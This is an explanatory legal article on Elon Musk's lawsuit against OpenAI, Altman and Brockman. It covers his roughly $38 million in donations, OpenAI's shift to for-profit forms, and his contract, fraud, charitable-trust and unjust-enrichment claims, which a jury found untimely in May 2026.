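# Musk's legal claims against OpenAI's for-profit shift: charitable trust, founding agreement and unjust enrichment

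## Musk's donations, OpenAI's changing structure and the course of the lawsuit

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit over how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went from a nonprofit to a largely commercial business. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and two of its other founders, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. He argued that they had taken his money for a charity and used it to build a company. They answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not control it. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had filed too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

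The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had wronged Musk (Fortune, 2026), so his legal theories remain largely untested. Musk said that the founders had made a "founding agreement" with him, his name for their commitments that OpenAI would be nonprofit, open and for public benefit. He said that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which is property that someone holds under a duty to use it for a stated charitable purpose. He also alleged unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had unjustly kept a benefit they received at his expense.

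### The gifts

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever set up OpenAI in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Gonzalez Rogers's ruling of 15 January 2026, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, gives the fullest account of Musk's donations. He gave approximately $38 million, including quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. The roughly $25 million left after rent is enough for only five quarterly payments, so he cannot have paid $5 million in all eight quarters. Musk testified that he stopped the quarterly payments after he began to suspect, in 2017, that his co-founders were tricking him.

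Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent for much longer. After resigning from the board on 20 February 2018, he paid just under $10 million toward the offices, with the last payment on 14 September 2020. Roughly three quarters of the money he gave therefore reached OpenAI while he was still on its board.

None of Musk's money went directly to OpenAI. He first gave to YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that accepts gifts for a new one until the new one has its own tax-exempt status. Once OpenAI had that status, Musk used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which owns the money while the donor advises where it goes. The donor can take a tax deduction immediately but cannot get the money back, and the sponsor has no legal duty to follow the advice. In practice the sponsors followed Musk's advice,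 and no party to the case could identify a time when YC.org or a fund failed to pass his money on. OpenAI would still argue that Musk had lost the right to sue by giving through intermediaries.

Older accounts give a higher total. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers referred to Musk's "undisputed $44+ million donations" in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Two months later, her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) repeated the $44 million figure in summarizing the plaintiffs' argument about their losses. Both orders predate the exhibits behind the $38 million figure, which the parties filed after exchanging documents and questioning witnesses under oath. None of the three orders explains the $6 million difference. Most likely, the earlier figure came from Musk's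 side and nobody had yet needed to check it against the payments. Reports that say $44 million or $45 million appear to follow that earlier figure.

Musk donated the money and received no shares, although AP also writes loosely of him "investing" it. Without shares, he had none of the rights that an early investor could have used against the company, which is a large part of why his lawyers turned to trust law and unjust enrichment.

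### OpenAI's corporate forms

By 2017 the founders had come to think that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, would need far more capital than donors could supply. They argued by email that year over what to do about it. Three new legal forms followed after Musk left the board:

- OpenAI, Inc., December 2015: a nonprofit corporation to fund AI research, with a founding document that rules out "the private gain of any person".
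- OpenAI LP, March 2019: a for-profit subsidiary that could take in outside capital, with a cap on what investors and employees could earn from it.
- OpenAI Global, LLC, 2023: the company that replaced OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors, and in which Microsoft agreed that January to invest $10 billion.
- OpenAI Group PBC, October 2025: a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the shareholders' returns. The nonprofit received 26 percent of it and Microsoft 27 percent.

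The press and the court both call OpenAI's restructuring a "conversion", which can mislead because the original nonprofit never dissolved. In May 2025 OpenAI also gave up a plan to separate the business from the nonprofit's board. But in 2019 it had moved nearly all its intellectual property and all its employees to the for-profit side, and Microsoft's billions went there too. Musk argued that this left the charity he had paid for mostly a shell, even though it still existed legally.

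### From the first complaint to summary judgment

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. He withdrew that suit in June without explanation, as Fortune (2025) noted, and on 5 August 2024 he filed the federal case that went to trial. The court later counted back from that August date to decide whether he had sued in time.

In November 2024 Musk expanded the case to 26 claims in a 107-page complaint. His new co-plaintiffs were xAI, his AI company, which has since become part of SpaceX, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has helped run several of his businesses and is the mother of four of his children. The defendants were now Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and twenty entities under its control, Microsoft, Reid Hoffman, Deannah Templeton, and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Hoffman had sat on the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft at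 the same time, and Templeton, a Microsoft employee, had held a nonvoting observer's seat at OpenAI. Musk had wanted Bonta on his side, but named him as a defendant when he did not respond.

Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would keep things as they were until trial. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that he will probably win and that he will otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. On 4 March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused all four orders that the plaintiffs wanted, including one that would have barred steps toward a for-profit OpenAI. On that request she called Musk's chances "a toss-up". She thought the public had a stake in the answer, and she offered an early trial on the trust claim because the whole case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. Most of the suit's 26 claims were still pending. Fortune wrongly reported that the suit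 had contained four claims, which was the number of injunction requests, and that three were gone.

The offer of an early trial led Gonzalez Rogers to divide the case into two phases on 4 April 2025. She adopted OpenAI's proposal for what should go first. Phase one covered the claims about Musk's gifts and what he said OpenAI had promised in return. She left the antitrust claims, which allege illegal restraints on competition, for phase two.

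OpenAI and Microsoft next asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the phase-one claims. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. In her order of 1 May 2025, she dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract because both sides agreed that no single document contained one, and she did not accept that a string of emails could form one. She also dismissed several other claims, but allowed those for fraud, breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and breach of an implied-in-fact contract to proceed. An implied-in-fact contract is a real contract shown by the parties' conduct rather than by written or spoken terms.

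Musk filed a revised complaint on 22 May. In August the judge dismissed the claims he had revised, this time without allowing him to amend them again, The American Bazaar reported. In October, when ordered to choose between his unjust enrichment and implied contract claims, he kept unjust enrichment.

The last obstacle before trial was summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim when no important fact is in real dispute. The judge must read the evidence in the way that most favors the side resisting the motion, so a defendant who loses has lost only the chance to avoid a trial. OpenAI lost its motion on 15 January 2026, when Gonzalez Rogers found factual disputes on all four claims against it, including over when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong. Microsoft got rid of two of the three claims against it but still faced one of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly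 giving substantial help to another's breach of duty. The ruling quotes private notes by Brockman that look bad for OpenAI, but it was not a near-win for Musk, because Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whose account was true.

### The trial

The District Court's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), which Gonzalez Rogers signed on 16 March, set jury selection for 27 April. She allowed nine jurors and no alternates, and gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases and Microsoft eight. She wrote that the jury would decide whether Musk had filed each claim within its limitations period, and that she would not divide the trial into parts. A month later, however, Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that all sides had agreed to her proposal to hear liability first and remedies afterward, with an advisory jury for the liability part.

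An advisory jury gives a verdict that guides the judge but is not binding. Federal judges can use one where the parties have no right to a binding verdict, and that right depends largely on what the plaintiff asks for. A party who claims money damages, which compensate for a loss, can usually insist on a jury. Equitable relief covers orders that a judge makes as a matter of fairness, such as stopping or undoing a transaction, removing someone from office, or making a wrongdoer hand over gains, which is called disgorgement. Disgorgement is equitable even though it ends in a payment. By the time of trial, Musk wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board and any money paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, with none for himself.

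Musk narrowed the case again on 24 April, three days before jury selection, by dropping his fraud claims. Fortune (2026) reported that two claims remained: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury would also hear the aiding and abetting claim against Microsoft, which could succeed only if there had been a breach of trust.

Musk testified on three days. Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and two former OpenAI directors who had voted to fire Altman in 2023 also testified. On 18 May the jury deliberated for less than two hours. Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the trust and unjust enrichment claims as untimely, which left nothing to decide at the remedies stage. The claim against Microsoft was dismissed the same day, according to ICTbusiness' *Musk Loses Lawsuit Against Altman*. Musk said he would appeal and called Gonzalez Rogers a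 "terrible activist Oakland judge", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The table groups the main claims by how they ended. Two rows mention fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest.

| Claim | Against | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | Went to trial; judge dismissed it as too late, May 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | Went to trial; judge dismissed it as too late, May 2026 |
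| Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty | Microsoft | Went to trial; judge dismissed it, May 2026 |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | Musk dropped both, April 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment; interference with contract | Microsoft | Judge ended both at summary judgment, January 2026 |
| Breach of implied-in-fact contract | Altman, OpenAI | Musk dropped it, October 2025 |
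| Breach of express contract; false advertising under California law; racketeering; breach of fiduciary duty to OpenAI itself | Various defendants | Judge dismissed them, 2025 |
| Self-dealing; overlapping directors at OpenAI and Microsoft | Various defendants | Judge dismissed both, March 2025 |
| Antitrust; unfair competition; false advertising under federal law | Various defendants | Judge deferred them to phase two |

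Phase two covers nine claims, most of them antitrust. Early in the case, xAI argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors. Altman denied it under oath, and Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence thin. OpenAI's counterclaims are also pending in phase two. Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* reported that OpenAI accuses Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with its business through a "years-long harassment campaign" of press statements, social media posts, lawsuits and a "sham bid" for its assets. Musk and other buyers made that bid, worth $97.4 billion, in February 2025.

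On 1 July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate everything that had not reached final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). On 10 July, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could get the antitrust claims a hearing, but they doubted the claims would advance far, given how skeptical the judge had been.

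## The alleged founding agreement and the broken-promise claims

Musk had no contract claim left by the time of the trial, but his case began as one. When he sued in San Francisco in February 2024, his lead allegation was that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a contract with him, which he called the "Founding Agreement." According to his *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), the agreement had two terms. The new lab would be a nonprofit that developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity, not to maximize profits for shareholders. It would also be open source, publishing its technology for others to use and withholding it only for safety reasons.

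No signed document contains the terms of the alleged founding agreement. Musk pieced them together from emails between the founders, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and the blog post that announced the lab.

### The documents of 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first. He suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent a detailed proposal in which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and the lab would start with seven to ten people. Musk answered, "Agree on all."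 In November Brockman wrote to Musk that he hoped the group would be neutral and collaborate widely, and Musk told him he would commit funding.

The certificate of incorporation, which created OpenAI as a legal entity, followed on 8 December. Under it, OpenAI exists only for charitable or educational purposes, and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to them. It also states that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Three days later, the launch post described a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

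These documents support Musk's nonprofit term much better than his open-source term. "Seek to" and "when applicable" give OpenAI far more room to keep technology secret than a rule that allows secrecy only for safety reasons. The lines Musk quoted from Altman's June proposal concern who would own the technology and don't mention publishing. OpenAI (2025) noted in its motion for summary judgment that it amended the certificate in April 2020 to say it would seek to "distribute" its technology instead of open sourcing it.

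Musk dated the breach to 2023. He alleged that OpenAI had licensed GPT-4, released that March, exclusively to Microsoft, kept the model's design secret, charged for its use, and let Microsoft take a seat on the nonprofit's board. He did not list OpenAI's 2019 creation of a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, as a breach. He alleged that OpenAI had originally set up the subsidiary to fund the nonprofit mission "as set forth in the Founding Agreement". So as he first described it, the agreement allowed a for-profit arm as long as it served the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers summarized the alleged promise as one never to operate for profit, which is cruder than what he described and easier to ridicule.

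### Whether this was a contract

A contract needs terms definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them. Both sides must agree to those terms, and each must give something in exchange (consideration). These requirements apply both to an express contract, which the parties state in writing or speech, and to an implied-in-fact contract, which rests on their conduct.

Some of the alleged terms are more definite than others. "OpenAI will be a nonprofit" is reasonably clear, although nobody wrote down how long that would last or how large a for-profit subsidiary could grow before the promise lost most of its meaning. The open-source term is harder to apply. A court would have to decide which technology it covered, how soon OpenAI had to publish it, and who would judge whether a safety concern was genuine. In the federal case, OpenAI argued that Musk could not point to any specific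 promise, CryptoSlate reported. OpenAI had earlier objected that his state complaint was so vague that everyone had to guess at the allegations, according to Law360's *‘Make Believe’ Can’t Form Basis Of Lawsuit, OpenAI Says* (2024). That objection is about how Musk's lawyers wrote the complaint, but the claim itself has a related weakness, because a plaintiff who has to assemble an agreement from scattered documents will have trouble stating exactly what is in it.

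Musk's best evidence of assent is his reply "Agree on all", which plainly accepts a written proposal. But he sent it more than five months before OpenAI existed and before Altman had recruited Brockman. At most, it shows a deal between Musk and Altman about an organization they might set up. Only Jonathan Levy, the incorporator, signed the certificate, which was filed with the state of Delaware and does not name Musk. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024), filed on 6 March, argued that the certificate and emails "on their face show no promises to Musk". Microsoft later pointed out that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax-exempt status disclosed no agreement with him either.

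Musk replied that a court can read several documents together as one contract. He cited an earlier case in which the terms of a corporate charter had supported a contract claim, Local News Matters reported. This is generally right, but he still needed some evidence that the others meant to bind themselves to him personally, and not just to describe the charity they were starting. In February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Toberoff answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust". She said that was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake", according to Fortune (2025). A handshake can make a contract, so her remark did not settle the legal question, but it shows how unusual she found the arrangement.

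Nobody disputes that Musk gave OpenAI a great deal. Besides the money, he alleged that he advised on research, lent the lab his name, recruited for it, and persuaded Sutskever to leave Google with a phone call on launch day. But OpenAI disputed that he gave any of this in exchange for a promise. People often donate to charities because they like the stated mission, and they do not usually make a contract by doing so. OpenAI argued that Musk had not alleged that his early donations depended on a specific business plan. The money he gave later looks more like part of a bargain, because in September 2017 he told the others that he would stop paying unless they committed to the nonprofit.

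Musk's fallback claim in the state suit was promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even if that person gave nothing in exchange. This would have solved his consideration problem, but he would still have had to identify a clear promise.

### How the contract claims ended

On 27 March 2024, OpenAI filed a demurrer in the state case, the state-court counterpart of a motion to dismiss, and called the Founding Agreement "make-believe". Musk dropped the suit on 11 June, the day before the hearing on the demurrer, so no state judge ruled on whether the agreement existed. The timing suggests that his lawyers expected to lose at the hearing, but not necessarily that they had given up on the theory. Judges often let a plaintiff rewrite a complaint that fails, and Musk filed a longer complaint in federal court within two months.

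In the federal case, Musk brought both kinds of contract claim against Altman and OpenAI but not against Brockman, according to the headings of Gonzalez Rogers's May 2025 order. The evidence had not changed much. When Gonzalez Rogers refused the preliminary injunction in March 2025, she noted that no contract or gift document with terms and conditions existed apart from a series of emails. She also rejected OpenAI's position that there was "no evidence" that the defendants had solicited Musk's donations with specific commitments, Courthouse News reported.

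Two months later she dismissed the express contract claim but let the implied one proceed, without finding that a contract existed. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quoted her reasoning that Musk had adequately alleged a contract "manifested by the alleged conduct" of OpenAI, and had also alleged that he kept his side of it, that OpenAI broke it and that he suffered harm. The emails were not enough to support an express contract, but the implied claim could also draw on years of behavior. Musk had donated and recruited, while OpenAI had operated as a nonprofit and, on his account, published its early models along with papers explaining how they worked.

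Before summary judgment, the judge ordered Musk to choose between implied contract and unjust enrichment, and on 9 October 2025 he chose unjust enrichment. The two claims conflict because his unjust enrichment claim was based on quasi-contract, which a court imposes to prevent unfair gain when the parties made no real contract. By choosing it, Musk gave up his "allegations that a contract existed between the parties", in the words of the judge's order, as quoted by OpenAI.

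Eight days later OpenAI moved for summary judgment and used Musk's decision to drop the contract claim against him. It called the claim his "marquee" claim and told the judge that when its lawyers questioned him about it under oath, he "offered no facts, only evasion". The public copy of the motion redacts the testimony behind that remark, so outsiders cannot check it. Another possible explanation for his decision is that unjust enrichment may have seemed easier to prove, because it depends on whether keeping a benefit would be unfair rather than on exact terms and mutual assent. Dropping the contract claim also weakened one of OpenAI's defenses to the fraud claim, which was that California law limits a plaintiff's ability to recast a broken contract as fraud. OpenAI left that argument out of its motion but reserved the right to raise it again.

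Musk could no longer ask the court to enforce the alleged founding agreement as a contract, but he could still argue that OpenAI had broken it as part of his unjust enrichment claim. In the January 2026 summary judgment ruling on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers described that claim as based on allegations that Musk and OpenAI "had an implied agreement" and that OpenAI had not complied with its terms.

His choice did lose him a claim against Microsoft for tortious interference with contract, which means deliberately causing someone to break a contract with another person. That claim requires a valid contract, and Musk had just stopped arguing that he had one. Microsoft made the point in a footnote, his side conceded it at the hearing on 7 January 2026, and the judge ended the claim a week later. She had already dismissed the same claim against OpenAI's for-profit companies in 2025.

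### The September 2017 exchange

The fraud claims relied mostly on what the founders said two years after the launch. During the 2017 argument over how to raise more capital, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favor a for-profit affiliate. On 20 September Musk wrote, "Guys, I've had enough." He said they could "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool who was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup".

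Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, also told him that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure and that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it". In November, Brockman and Sutskever presented Musk with ways to raise more donations. As late as January 2018, Brockman told him that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because the "moral high ground" was its biggest tool.

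Musk had asked for a firm commitment, and Altman replied with enthusiasm. Since Altman was answering an ultimatum, Musk could fairly have read the email as agreement. But its wording was loose enough for OpenAI's lawyers to argue that it only expressed how Altman felt.

OpenAI also disputed that Musk was the one founder defending the charity. It said from the start of the litigation that he had supported a for-profit OpenAI as long as he controlled it. The summary judgment record contains evidence for both sides. Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", but he also insisted during the restructuring talks that it remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

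### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawyers obtained the most damaging evidence in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. Brockman had kept private notes, which Musk calls a diary, on his computer. In September 2017 Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin both the others' ability to choose and "the economics".

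Brockman's most important notes for the fraud claim date from 6 November 2017 and the following days. After talking with Sutskever, he recorded the conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. He then wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that he did not want to, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight, in which Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". After a meeting with Musk, he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". A few days later, under the heading "our plan", he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should "flip to a for profit".

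Brockman's notes could support a claim of promissory fraud, which means making a promise without intending to keep it. California courts treat any promise as implying that the speaker intends to carry it out, so a promise made without that intention misstates a fact about the speaker's state of mind. Someone who makes an honest promise and later breaks it may be liable for breach of contract but has not committed fraud. The plaintiff therefore has to prove what the speaker was thinking at the time, and direct evidence of that, such as Brockman's notes, is rare.

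Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury could read the notes as showing that Brockman "intended to deceive". She wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed because that would be "a lie", which was a little harsher than the notes because it left out the condition about becoming a b-corp three months later. That reading is permissible at summary judgment, but a jury would have seen the full sentence.

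In its motion, OpenAI argued that there was no evidence the founders had misled Musk in 2017, and that their assurances were "at best, expressions of present feeling". On that view, the notes record people who had not made up their minds. Brockman's wording partly supports this. He wrote that he did not want to claim a commitment, and he called converting without Musk wrong, which is not how someone usually writes about a settled plan to cheat. The dates also help OpenAI, because the November notes come more than six weeks after the September assurances and are weaker evidence of what anyone intended in September. The notes are also Brockman's, whereas Altman sent the email that Musk relied on most. But this reading does not explain well why Brockman was still reassuring Musk in January 2018, after writing that his side truly wanted the b-corp.

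### The fraud claims at summary judgment

To prove fraud in California, a plaintiff must show a false statement, knowledge that it was false, an intent to make someone rely on it, justified reliance and resulting harm. OpenAI argued that Musk could not prove a false statement or reliance, and that he had sued too late.

OpenAI cited an appeals court's view that promises too vague to enforce as a contract cannot support a fraud claim either. It also cited a case in which a judge found that calling oneself "committed" to a company was too vague to be fraudulent. In her 2025 ruling on the complaint, Gonzalez Rogers called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified legally binding promises. In January 2026 she held that the assurances to Musk could count as statements of fact, because they concerned whether OpenAI would keep its nonprofit structure.

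To dispute Musk's claim of reliance, OpenAI pointed to his testimony about his suspicions in 2017. He had stopped his quarterly payments that August, a month before the assurances he says deceived him. Musk answered that Altman and Brockman had talked him out of his doubts and that he kept giving until September 2020. He testified that he agreed to continue once he understood that "the fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued". The judge left a jury to decide whether he had believed them and whether that was reasonable.

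The order of events could have greatly reduced Musk's damages even if he had won. Statements made in September 2017 cannot have induced donations he had already made, and most of what he paid afterward was office rent. Gonzalez Rogers treated this as a problem for his damages, not as a reason to end the claim. He could have avoided the problem by proving that the deception began in 2015. She seemed open to that at the January hearing, where she said that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised at the founding not to convert OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). But Brockman's notes contain nothing about anyone's intentions in 2015, so Musk would have had much less evidence from that period.

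Musk had also sued for constructive fraud, which occurs when someone breaches a special duty of loyalty to another person by misleading them. The plaintiff does not have to prove an intent to deceive. Musk argued that OpenAI owed him such a duty because his gifts had created a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go forward because the trust claim it depended on had survived.

### Why Musk dropped fraud

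By 21 April 2026, Musk had agreed to drop his fraud claims, three months after winning the right to take them to a jury. His lawyers had raised the idea in their proposed jury instructions. In a pair of filings, he also promised to seek no award for himself, xAI or any fund he controls, as MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reported. The judge had been concerned that he would use the trial to enrich himself. She approved the dismissal three days later, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026).

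Musk said he dropped the fraud claims to "streamline the case for trial". In a filing quoted in *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), his lawyers wrote that the trust and unjust enrichment claims related most directly to his goal of holding OpenAI to its charitable mission.

The blog pointed to another consideration, money. A plaintiff who proves fraud can often win punitive damages, meant to punish the wrongdoer, on top of compensation for the loss. Musk had already stopped asking for compensation, and Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that he therefore could not win punitive damages either. If so, the fraud claims could win him little more than the other two claims could. They would still have required him to prove that he believed Altman and Brockman in the autumn of 2017, and OpenAI's lawyers would have answered with his own testimony that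 he already suspected a swindle. Musk never gave this as a reason, though it would have been a sensible one.

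## Whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust

Breach of charitable trust was Musk's main claim when the trial opened. To win on it, he first had to prove that his donations had created a trust, which an ordinary donation to a charity does not do. Musk gave $38 million, less than a third of the about $133.2 million in charitable contributions that OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020.

### What a charitable trust requires

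Gonzalez Rogers took her test from *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve*, a 1999 decision by a California appeals court. As she explained in the January 2026 ruling on FindLaw, a charitable trust requires an intention to create a trust, property for the trust to hold, and a charitable purpose. The intention must come from the settlor, the person whose property and intention create the trust, and there must be "a proper manifestation" of it. A donor's private hope that a charity will spend the money in a certain way therefore does not create a trust, but a clear instruction may, even if the donor never uses the word "trust".

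Musk's cash clearly counts as property. He also claimed to have contributed his time, his expertise, and the use of his reputation and contacts. OpenAI replied that a trust can hold only property, and that California law does not treat a person's knowledge, skill and labor as property that a trust can hold. If OpenAI is right, Musk's advice and recruiting could help him show that it owed him something, but they could not be part of a trust.

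A trust arises when a donor hands over property for a stated purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The recipient must then use the property for that purpose. Unlike a contract, a trust does not require a bargain, so Musk could give up his contract claim in October 2025 and still argue that OpenAI had held his money in trust.

A trust is harder to distinguish from every charity's duty to follow its founding documents, partly because judges sometimes call that duty a trust too. OpenAI's motion for summary judgment quoted *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, a 1953 case in which the California Supreme Court said that all the assets of a purely charitable corporation are "impressed with a charitable trust" because of the purposes in its articles. In that loose sense, OpenAI has held its property in trust since it was founded, no matter who paid for it. But that duty comes from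 the charter and covers every donor's money, and the state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing it. Musk needed a trust that came from his own gifts and carried his own terms.

### The hospital example

Both sides relied on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts to distinguish a trust from an ordinary donation. The Restatement is a summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. California courts often look to it for guidance, though it is not a statute. Section 28 lists the purposes that count as charitable, including the advancement of knowledge and other aims that benefit the community. Under a comment on that section, a gift to a charitable institution such as a hospital is charitable but creates no trust if it is made outright or for the institution's general purposes. A gift for a specific purpose, "such as to support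 medical research", does create a trust.

A charity decides how to spend a general-purpose gift and may use it for any of its aims, so a hospital can spend one on research, nurses or a new roof. If the hospital accepts money for medical research, it must keep that money for research, even if it needs a new roof.

The purpose can still be broad. Under section 28, promoting research or helping the poor is enough. This seems to conflict with the rule about general-purpose gifts, because a hospital's general purposes are no vaguer than "the poor". The best way to reconcile the two is probably to ask whether the donor restricted the recipient's use of the money at all. Someone who sets up a fund for the poor has told the trustee what to do with the money, but a hospital that receives a check with no instructions can decide for itself.

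OpenAI is a difficult case for this test because it did so few things in its early years. A hospital treats patients, trains doctors and does research, so a gift for research supports only one of its activities. OpenAI existed to develop AI and share the results, so a gift for open, nonprofit AI research had more or less the same purpose as the whole organization.

### Musk's two terms

Musk said that he had attached two terms to his gifts: OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and it would be open source. His argument for a trust can be set out in five steps:

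1. Musk gave about $38 million, and OpenAI received it.
2. He gave the money on the two terms.
3. He made the terms known, and OpenAI accepted the money on that basis.
4. A gift on those terms has a specific charitable purpose and is not for OpenAI's general purposes.
5. OpenAI therefore held the money in trust and could use it only in keeping with the terms.

OpenAI disputed both that Musk set the terms and made them known, and that terms like these can create a trust. The first is a question of fact that depends on what he and the other founders wrote and said, while the second is mostly a question of law.

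### The "toss-up" of March 2025

Gonzalez Rogers first weighed the evidence for a trust when Musk asked her to block OpenAI's conversion before trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she refused because she thought it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a trust. For that motion, she accepted that Musk had the right to sue over one.

There was no gift document, so she had to rely on the founders' emails. She called them "highly suggestive" because they described altruistic motives and included reassurances from Altman and Brockman when Musk seemed upset. But there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She decided that the emails were not enough on their own to justify an injunction.

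A judge deciding on an injunction also has to consider the public interest and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that if Musk's donations had created a trust, the balance between the parties "would certainly tip" toward him, and preventing a breach would serve the public. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, concluded that the entire case would depend on whether there was a trust.

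Legal scholars disagreed about Musk's prospects. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford read the order to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that the judge needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School, who was more doubtful, told Meyer that without a binding contract, a donor can no more stop a nonprofit from converting than a parent can choose a grown child's career. A restricted gift can bind a charity without a contract, so her comparison, though fair for an ordinary donor, applies to Musk only if his gifts were unrestricted, which was the point in dispute.

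### OpenAI's objection and the January 2026 ruling

When OpenAI asked for summary judgment in October 2025, after questioning Musk under oath, its lawyers argued that his supposed restrictions only repeated what OpenAI had already told the public in its certificate of incorporation and its charter, a later statement of its principles. All donors give on the understanding that a charity will follow its stated mission. If repeating that mission were enough to create a trust, almost any gift could create one, and the rule about general-purpose gifts would mean very little. The lawyers cited *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford*, a 2023 Connecticut case in which the court said that the "only limitation" on a gift for general purposes is that the organization must use it as its founding documents require.

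They also cited OpenAI's tax filings and audited financial statements, which reported no restricted donations. Musk had access to these filings and did not object. The records are useful evidence because OpenAI prepared them long before the trial, but they are limited by how the tax authority's instructions define a restriction. Under those instructions, a restriction counts only if it is more specific than the purposes in an organization's articles. An accountant following that definition would have left out Musk's terms because they matched the articles, which is also why OpenAI's lawyers dismissed them.

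OpenAI's last argument concerned the money Musk gave through YC.org and his donor-advised funds. Its lawyers said that he had no power to make these intermediaries impose restrictions on OpenAI, and that there was no evidence they had imposed any.

Gonzalez Rogers rejected the main objection, finding no case law requiring a donor to add conditions beyond a charity's existing mission. She also used the hospital example against OpenAI. Medical research is "intertwined in the fabric" of a research hospital, she wrote, yet a gift to support it creates a trust. She thought the same was true of a condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and open-source organization.

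Her comparison does not fully answer OpenAI's argument. Even if research is central to a hospital, the hospital also does other things, so a gift for research still limits how it can spend the money. She did not explain what Musk's terms would have stopped OpenAI from doing with his money when it arrived.

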